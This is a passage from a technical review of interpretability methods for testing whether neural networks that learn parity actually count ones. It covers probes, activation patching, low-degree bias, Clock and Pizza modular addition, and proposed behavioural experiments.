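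Garcia offers a geometric explanation. The model's output layer has one direction in activation space for each digit, and the direction in which the count varies is almost at right angles to all of them, no better aligned than a random direction. The output layer therefore hardly responds to the count, even though the activations encode it. *RepProbe* (2026) describes a similar gap in a model that counts repeated actions in videos. A linear probe on the activations just before the output layer gave a more accurate count than the model did.

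A parity network might likewise contain an accurate count that has no effect on its answer, and compute the answer using a tree or some other method.

### From a readable count to a used one

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested whether a count that can be read from a model's internals affects its answer. They had six open-weight models (20 to 120 billion parameters) count long sequences of identical items. A linear probe could read the count at every depth they tried. Within the range where the model itself could count reliably, the probe's rounded prediction in early layers was exact 69% to 96% of the time.

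They then changed the count that the probe had found. Changing it at the last position of the prompt had essentially no effect on the answer in any model. When they shifted it at every item's position, from the middle layers onward, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the internal count in three of the six models, and didn't change in the other three. Shifts of the same size in random directions had little effect.

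This makes a negative result hard to interpret. An experimenter who had edited only the last position would have concluded that none of the six models uses the count, although three use it earlier in the computation.

Dai and Fan had more success with a larger edit. They replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence with a different count, let the model read further items, and checked whether its final answer continued exactly from the inserted count. It did in 10 of 13 cases for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, 7 of 18 for the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, and 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b. Inserting activations from a sequence with the same count changed nothing.

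*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) is the closest precedent for a patching test on a small trained network. Its networks read between 1 and 20 symbols, followed by a signal, and then had to produce the same number of response symbols. Training included no labels for the numbers. Unlike parity, this task requires an exact count, so finding one in these networks was less surprising than it would be in a parity network.

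For the recurrent networks, the researchers learned a rotation of the hidden state that gathered the count into a few coordinates. They copied those coordinates from one run into another and checked whether the network then produced the right number of symbols for the inserted count. In the main version of the task, the swaps usually worked, and the networks behaved as if they counted up before the signal and down after it. The swaps worked less often for larger counts and for larger differences between the two runs, so the stored numbers were somewhat inexact.

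One of their results shows why correlation is not enough to identify the units that hold the count. In a recurrent network with 20 hidden units, the activity of two units closely followed the count. But copying both units from one run to another transferred the count in only 39.9% of trials, and the failed trials were not consistently close to the expected result. The network had spread the count over many units, including some that didn't look like counters.

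The transformers solved the same task differently. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state at the latest position after the first of two layers, and in 96.4% of trials this did not change the transformer's behavior. The transformer was recomputing what it needed from the earlier symbols at each step instead of updating a stored count. In a simplified one-layer transformer, they could still control the count by adding the contribution of an extra symbol to the attention sum, which changed where the transformer stopped as intended in every trial.

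### Controls for probes

A transformer with small random weights attends almost evenly to every position, so its activations already roughly encode the fraction of ones. On strings of fixed length, a linear probe could probably recover the count from these activations before the network is trained. The first control is therefore to train the same probe on an untrained network. The probe's accuracy on the trained network is evidence that the network learned to represent the count only if it exceeds this baseline.

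The second control checks whether the probe computes the count itself instead of reading it from the network. Garcia refers to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, in which a researcher trains the probe on labels unrelated to the network's task. If the probe learns those labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A related check is to leave some counts out of the probe's training. If a probe trained only on strings with 5 to 12 ones also reads counts of 13 and 14 correctly, it has found something like a number line rather than a separate pattern for each count.

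The count also has to vary independently of other quantities. Using strings of a fixed length prevents the probe from reading length instead of count, which may have happened with Venkatesh's word lists. If a network answers after every bit, the probe should use activations from one position at a time, because later positions usually have more ones before them. Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the items to be counted with other items, and found that the two varied along nearly perpendicular directions.

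Mistakes provide a further check. If a network that usually handles strings with 9 ones labels one of them "even" because it counted imprecisely, a probe should tend to read 8 or 10 for that string. If the probe still reads 9, either the error arose in the parity step or the network didn't use that count. This comparison would be especially helpful for the relative-position transformers of Shaw and colleagues, which often failed on long strings with familiar counts.

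None of these controls can establish that the network uses the count. For that, the experimenter has to change it.

### A patching test for parity

The test described here is a proposal, so its outcomes are predictions. The example network is a transformer that has learned the parity of 20-bit strings. Counts of 7, 12 and 14 ones are all common in training, so none should cause errors. On a string with 7 ones, the network answers "odd".

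The experimenter finds the part of the activations that appears to hold the count, at a layer earlier than those where a probe can read the answer. Then, while the network processes a string with 7 ones, the experimenter replaces only that part with the corresponding part from a run on a string with 12 ones. The input still has 7 ones, but if the network computes parity from the count, its answer should change from "odd" to "even".

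Next, the experimenter replaces the count of 12 with the count from a string with 14 ones. The answer should still be "even", but a probe downstream should read 14. If the transplanted part carried only the parity, the probe could not distinguish 14 from 12.

The downstream probe is better attached to quantities that a later layer has computed, such as the hidden units of the next MLP, than to the vector passed between layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the inserted value reaches later layers even if none of them uses it. A probe on that vector could simply find what the experimenter put there.

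The transplanted part might contain both the count and the parity, with later layers using only the parity. To rule this out, the experimenter can push the activation step by step from 7 to 11 and check that the answer alternates. If later layers only compare a stored bit with a threshold, moving the activation in a straight line can change the answer at most once. If the counts lie along a curve, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the experimenter should follow the curve by inserting the average activation for each count.

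| Change to a run with 7 ones | The network takes the count modulo 2 | The edited part holds only a parity bit | The count is readable but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 7 from another arrangement | odd | odd | odd |
| Insert 12 | even | even | odd |
| Insert 14 | even | even | odd |
| Downstream probe after inserting 14 | reads 14 | cannot tell 14 from 12 | may read 14 |
| Step through 8, 9, 10, 11 | even, odd, even, odd | at most one change | odd throughout |

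The first row is a control. If an edit changes the answer without changing the count, it has damaged something else. Edits of the same size in random directions are another control. The experimenter should report the results separately for each pair of counts, because Grant and colleagues found that large differences were harder to transfer.

A second version of the test would link the internal count to the errors at unfamiliar counts. A network like those of Anil and colleagues, trained on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones, might answer "odd" whenever there are more than 20. It would then correctly answer "even" for a string with 12 ones and wrongly answer "odd" for one with 22. Inserting the count of 22 into the run with 12 should change the answer from "even" to "odd", although both counts are even. Inserting the count of 12 into the run with 22 should correct the mistake. These results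 would be strong evidence that the errors come from a parity step that fails on unfamiliar counts.

If the answer doesn't change in these tests, the experimenter may have edited the wrong place. The results from Dai and Fan suggest trying all positions and several layers, not just the last position. For transformers, swapping hidden states may work less well than the method Grant and colleagues used on their one-layer network, which leaves the string unchanged and adds the contribution of one extra 1 to the attention sum. If the network counts, this should reverse its answer, and adding a second 1 should reverse it back.

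## Why patterns of error do not identify the algorithm

The patching tests described above have only been proposed, so the main evidence that transformers count is the errors they make. Other explanations predict the same or nearly the same errors, and the best developed of these does not involve a count.

### The low-degree explanation

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, write each bit as +1 or −1. If −1 stands for a one, the parity of a string is the product of its bits, which is +1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number. Every other function of the bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, the majority of three bits is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, so the parity of 15 bits is a single product of degree 15.

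If training leaves out some strings, many functions fit the remaining ones perfectly. Abbe and colleagues argue that training tends to produce the function with the least weight on high-degree products. They prove this for some simple models, including a network whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, and find the same tendency in experiments with transformers.

To apply the idea to parity, they trained an MLP on 15-bit strings with at most 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 15 ones. (A limit of 7 still leaves half of the 32,768 possible strings.) They then calculated the coefficients of the function the network had learned. The lower the limit, the smaller the coefficient of the full 15-bit product and the larger the coefficients of low-degree products.

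A three-bit example shows how this can affect accuracy. Suppose training includes only the four strings with at most one 1. The function x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 fits all four and has degree 1.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Answer (odd if negative) | even | odd | odd | odd |
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The function gives the wrong answer for two ones and the right answer for three, as does a network that counts the ones and answers "odd" for every count it hasn't seen. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to output the product of two particular bits in 15-bit strings, never setting both bits to −1 during training. The transformer learned a function very close to the two-bit version, x1 + x2 − 1.

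Longer strings follow the same pattern. Abbe and colleagues prove that if training includes every string with at most r ones, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them all. Rearranging the bits leaves this training set unchanged, so it must also leave the function unchanged. The function therefore depends only on the count of ones, c, and is a polynomial in c of degree at most r. It changes sign r times between c = 0 and c = r, which is the most a polynomial of degree r can. It therefore gives the same answer for every string with more than r ones, while the correct answer alternates as c increases, so its accuracy alternates between 0% and 100%.

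A similar argument applies to the LaMDA models of Anil and colleagues, whose 30-bit training strings had 10 to 20 ones. The lowest-degree function that fits these strings has degree 10. Its ten sign changes all fall within the training range, so its output is "even" for every count below 10 or above 20. It therefore doesn't explain the models' apparent "odd" answers at high counts, and neither does the simplest ReLU network that counts.

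The published results of the 15-bit experiment are coefficients, not accuracy at each number of ones, so whether the MLP's accuracy alternated can't be determined from them. Squared error, which the paper's theorem on parity uses, wouldn't be enough to determine it either. In the three-bit example, the squared error is 16 at both two and three ones, although the answer is right at three.

### Whether a low-degree network counts

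Each 1 in the string lowers the sum x1 + x2 + x3 by 2, so with c ones the sum equals 3 − 2c and the function in the table equals 1 − 2c, a straight line in c. A ReLU network that receives the count and learns the answers for counts 0 and 1 in the simplest way extends the same line. The two explanations therefore predict the same output on all eight strings.

Whether that function counts the ones depends partly on the definition of counting. It adds up the bits and bases its answer on the total, which is counting in an ordinary sense. But it never tests whether the total is odd. It only checks whether the total is above or below one half, the kind of thresholding that Anil and colleagues describe.

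With one more count in training, two quite different computations can give the same function. If training includes strings with up to two ones, the lowest-degree fit is

1 − (x1 + x2 + x3) + (x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) = 2c² − 4c + 1

A network could count the ones and apply the formula on the right, or it could multiply the bits in pairs and add up the products, as on the left, without any unit that holds the count. The two networks give the same output on every possible input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. For example, both output 7 for 111 and so wrongly answer "even".

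The low-degree explanation is therefore mainly about which function the network learns, while the counting hypothesis is about how the network computes it. Both can be true of the same network. They conflict only if the network learns a low-degree function but computes it without counting, or if it counts but doesn't learn the lowest-degree fit.

A preference for low degree also may not be enough to explain the results. Anil and colleagues trained on only a million strings. A polynomial of degree 7 in 30 bits has about 2.8 million coefficients, so some polynomial of that degree almost certainly fits all million answers. But no polynomial of degree below 10 is right on every string with 10 to 20 ones. A network whose only preference was for low degree would therefore make mistakes on new strings with familiar counts, but the LaMDA models scored 100% on those. The theory of Abbe and colleagues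 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that training includes all the strings outside the excluded set. To explain LaMDA's perfect scores, the theory would have to add a preference for functions that treat all positions alike, which depend only on the count.

Abbe and colleagues' proof for networks with random hidden units also assumes that only a few of many bits matter, but the parity of a whole string depends on every bit. When they removed the irrelevant bits, the bias toward low-degree functions sometimes weakened or disappeared. In one test, a transformer had to learn the product of four bits, one of which was always +1 in training, so the lowest-degree function that fit the training data was the product of the other three. The transformer mostly learned this three-bit product when the input included a few irrelevant bits, but recovered almost the whole four-bit product when there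 were none.

The preference for low degree also depends on the type of attention. In a similar two-bit test, Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with causal attention and no position encodings on eight placements of the bits. In two of the placements, about half of the weight stayed on the higher-degree product. With position encodings, the largest share on that product was 17%. The transformers of Liu and colleagues had causal attention and position encodings, so they may have had some preference for low degree, but nobody has measured it on their task.

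### Quantities that vary with the count

A network's accuracy can fall as the number of ones increases even if the network doesn't count them, because changing the number of ones also changes other properties of the string.

At a fixed length, every additional one removes a zero. A 30-bit string with 25 ones has 5 zeros, and neither number occurred in the LaMDA training set. Since 30 is even, the number of zeros has the same parity as the number of ones, so a network that counted the zeros would be right at the same counts as one that counted the ones. The share of ones and the difference between ones and zeros also change with the number of ones. An experiment at a single length can't show which of these quantities the network uses.

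Strings with an unusual number of ones also tend to have unusual arrangements. About nine in ten 40-bit strings with 5 randomly placed ones contain a run of at least 11 zeros, compared with fewer than one in a hundred strings of 40 fair coin tosses. A network that processes the string in blocks, without counting the ones, might therefore fail on these strings because of their long runs. A simple control would be to arrange a familiar number of ones in unfamiliar runs, such as 20 zeros followed by 20 ones. A network that relies on the total should still give the right answer.

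The alternation in accuracy between 0% and 100% is weaker evidence for counting than it appears, because any network that gives a constant answer to unfamiliar strings produces it, whatever its algorithm. Suppose a network XORs the parities of several blocks but also has units that push the answer toward "odd" when more than two thirds of the bits are ones. Training won't correct those units if it never includes such strings. At 30 bits, the network would be right at every count up to 20 and then always answer "odd", without computing the total number of ones.

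#### Count and position

The networks of Liu and colleagues answered after every bit, so the same count could be common at one position and rare at another. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the chance of exactly 30 ones is about 10% at position 60 but only one in 43,000 at position 100. A failure at 30 ones in 100 bits would therefore suggest that the network had trouble with the share of ones, or with the combination of count and position, rather than with the number 30.

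The table compares how often three counts occur at the last position of 40-bit training strings with how often they occur anywhere in those strings.

| Count | Chance at position 40 | Average number of positions per string with this running count |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.007% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| 32 | 0.007% | 0.0001 |

The networks did worse at low running counts than at high ones, even though a count of 8 occurs about 18,000 times as often in training as a count of 32. Their errors therefore don't depend only on how often a count appeared in training. An unusual share of ones doesn't explain the difference either, because 8 and 32 are equally far from half of 40.

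The random shifts improved accuracy at low counts, but the share of ones could still be causing some of the remaining errors. In their experiments on length, Liu and colleagues added the same random number, up to 400, to every position number in a batch. This prevents the position number from indicating how many bits the network has read, but the network can still obtain the share of ones. Plotting a separate curve for each position, using networks trained with shifts, would show whether the remaining errors follow the share of ones.

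Liu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion that doesn't depend on these details. A parallel network, they write, can compute intermediate variables other than the state it has to track, and doing so makes it sensitive to how well training covers them. The curves support this well. Liu and colleagues give the count as an example of such a variable, but the share of ones would be another.

### Equal accuracy from different algorithms

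Different algorithms are known to produce the same answers in modular addition, a close relative of parity. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59. (With 2 in place of 59, this is XOR.) Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, but used it in two different ways.

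In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires it to multiply values from one number by values from the other, as attention can do. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in, using absolute values instead of multiplication. The midpoint can't distinguish the sums of pairs that are opposite each other on the circle, because it is always at the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

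Networks of both types reached 100% accuracy, so their answers were identical. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by the score each network gave the correct answer. In a Pizza network, this score is lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite, whereas in a Clock network it doesn't depend on their difference. The researchers grouped the inputs by difference and divided the average standard deviation of the scores within a group by the standard deviation over all inputs. The ratio was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

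Restricting a network to a single circle also revealed hidden errors. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33%, and the network failed completely at particular differences between the two inputs. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular arrangements, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. A test that only compared how well Clock and Pizza fit would have mislabeled most of these networks. The ALTA comparison could likewise mislabel a network that uses none of the algorithms it compares.

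Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines one of the Pizza networks and finds that both types use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisions. Each group of units responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In one group, for example, a unit that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Together, groups with different intervals identify one answer.

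The same holds for the three-bit function above. Both networks compute 2c² − 4c + 1, but only one forms the count first.

### Several explanations of one network

Looking inside a network does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues searched their XOR network, which had two hidden layers of three units, for every subnetwork that computes XOR perfectly by itself, and found 85. They then described the units of each subnetwork as logic gates, and found an average of 536 descriptions per subnetwork that matched the activations. As they increased the width of the hidden layers from 2 to 5 units, the median number of explanations per network grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

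These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for longer strings. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has to fit only four cases, whereas a count of up to 30 allows many more checks. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations in networks that had to compute several logic gates at once. But size alone may not solve the problem. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

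The lack of a unique explanation may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network. Someone who only wants to know which strings a parity network will get wrong can use either the low-degree explanation or the counting explanation wherever they agree. But the lack of a unique explanation does matter for the claim that the network counts, because that claim is about how the network works.

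Stricter standards can eliminate some explanations. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a program whose steps match successive parts of the network. The researcher must also supply translations in both directions: one reads the program's variables from the activations, as a probe does, and the other turns variables back into activations. The explanation then has to meet four conditions on nearly all inputs. For count-then-modulo and the string 1011, they are as follows:

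1. **Prefix equivalence.** The reading after the counting layers is 3, and the reading after the parity step is "odd".
2. **Component equivalence.** Each part does its own step correctly, given the reading before it. If the counting layers produce 4 by mistake, the parity step should give "even".
3. **Prefix replaceability.** If the program does the counting, and the researcher translates its 3 into activations and inserts them, the network's answer stays the same.
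4. **Component replaceability.** The answer also stays the same if the program replaces any single part of the network.

The conditions on single parts are not enough because errors accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps fails independently on 5% of inputs, only about 60% of inputs get through all ten without an error. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known analysis of modular addition included evidence similar to what conditions 2 and 4 require, but none for conditions 1 and 3.

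They regard the conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. More than one explanation of a network that stores the count and takes it modulo 2 would satisfy them. One such explanation is a program that keeps only the remainder of the count after division by 4. It treats 3 and 7 ones as the same value, and inserting the activations for either gives "odd", so it passes all four tests. This explanation is correct but incomplete, and the downstream probe in the proposed patching test would detect the difference.

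The test strings should include each number of ones equally often, and the program has to reproduce the network's wrong answers as well as its right answers.

### Behavioural tests that discriminate better

Experiments on outputs alone can still rule out more explanations than existing experiments have. The four designs below are proposals, although parts of them have precedents. In all four, the network should answer only once per string, because answering after every bit would expose it to the counts and combinations that the test is meant to withhold.

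#### Crossing count with length

Shaw and colleagues varied count and length separately, but all their strings with unfamiliar counts were also longer than those in training. A design with three training lengths avoids this. The training strings could have 20 bits with 0 to 8 ones, 40 bits with 0 to 16 ones, or 60 bits with 0 to 16 ones, so the share of ones never exceeds 40%. Both test sets in the table use lengths from training.

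| | 60 bits, 17 to 24 ones | 20 bits, 9 to 16 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Count | new | familiar |
| Share of ones | familiar | new |
| Network that has learned a parity for each count | fails | succeeds |
| Network that breaks down at unusual shares of ones | succeeds | fails |
| Network that has learned a parity for each pair of count and length | fails | fails |
| Running parity or tree, with enough layers | succeeds | succeeds |

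"Fails" here means that the network is right about half the time over the whole range of counts, whether it alternates between right and wrong answers from one count to the next or guesses at each count. The training strings contain few ones, which may make the task easier to learn. Abbe and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks learn parity more easily from strings in which one symbol is more common than the other.

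#### Withholding one interior count

An experimenter could train a network on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones, leaving out every string with exactly 15. The missing strings are otherwise ordinary, since half their bits are ones, their runs are typical, and training includes strings with 14 and 16 ones. None of the parity experiments described so far used this design.

If a network is wrong on nearly all strings with 15 ones and right on nearly all others, its answer must depend on the exact count or on something that tracks it very closely. A running parity, a tree, or a network that defaults to one answer on lopsided strings would not be expected to fail there. Success on strings with 15 ones would be less informative, because it would fit those methods as well as a counter that has learned a periodic rule or happens to give the right answer for 15.

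This test doesn't separate counting from the low-degree explanation. The lowest-degree polynomial through the other ten counts has eight sign changes, all of which are needed to fit those counts, so its sign stays the same between 14 and 16. Its output at 15 is therefore "even", as is the output of a ReLU network that fits the simplest line between the neighbouring counts.

#### Withholding arrangements

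An experimenter can separate those two explanations by withholding certain arrangements of ones from training while keeping every count. For example, training could include 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones but never a string that starts with two ones. A network that adds up the ones with equal weights has been trained on every count, so it should be right on the withheld strings.

A preference for low degree predicts the opposite if the training set includes every string that isn't withheld. On all the training strings, the product of the first two bits, x1x2, equals x1 + x2 − 1. Substituting this sum for x1x2 lowers the degree of the full 30-bit product by one, but on the withheld strings, where both bits are ones, the sum gives −3 instead of +1 and so reverses the answer. Limiting the number of ones to between 10 and 20 complicates the prediction because it allows fits of even lower degree.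 The test is therefore cleaner on short strings with any number of ones, where the training set can include all the remaining strings (24,576 of them at 15 bits).

A failure would not prove the low-degree explanation, because a network with separate rules for each position might also fail if it never learned what to do with two ones at the start. Repeating the test with other pairs of positions would show how general the failure is.

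#### Measuring scores among strings with equal counts

The method that Zhong and colleagues used on Clock and Pizza suggests a similar measurement for parity. Instead of recording only the answer, the experimenter records how strongly the network favours "odd" over "even". The important comparison is among strings with the same parity, since any accurate network gives different scores to odd and even strings. For strings of one length with an odd number of ones, the measure is

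R = (average standard deviation of scores within a single count) / (standard deviation of scores over all the odd counts)

If R is close to 0, rearranging the bits hardly changes the score, but going from 11 ones to 13 does. The function 1 − 2c is an extreme case, because its score depends only on the count. If R is close to 1, knowing the count hardly helps predict the score once its parity is known, as one would expect from a network that flips a stored bit.

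Neither result is decisive. A network with the flat-topped bumps of Liu and colleagues' construction counts the ones but gives the same score at every odd count, so any small noise would bring R close to 1. A low R could come from units that respond to the share of ones and shift the score without determining the answer. Separating the count from the share would also require comparing scores across lengths, using strings such as 20 bits with 5 ones, 60 bits with 5 ones and 60 bits with 15 ones.
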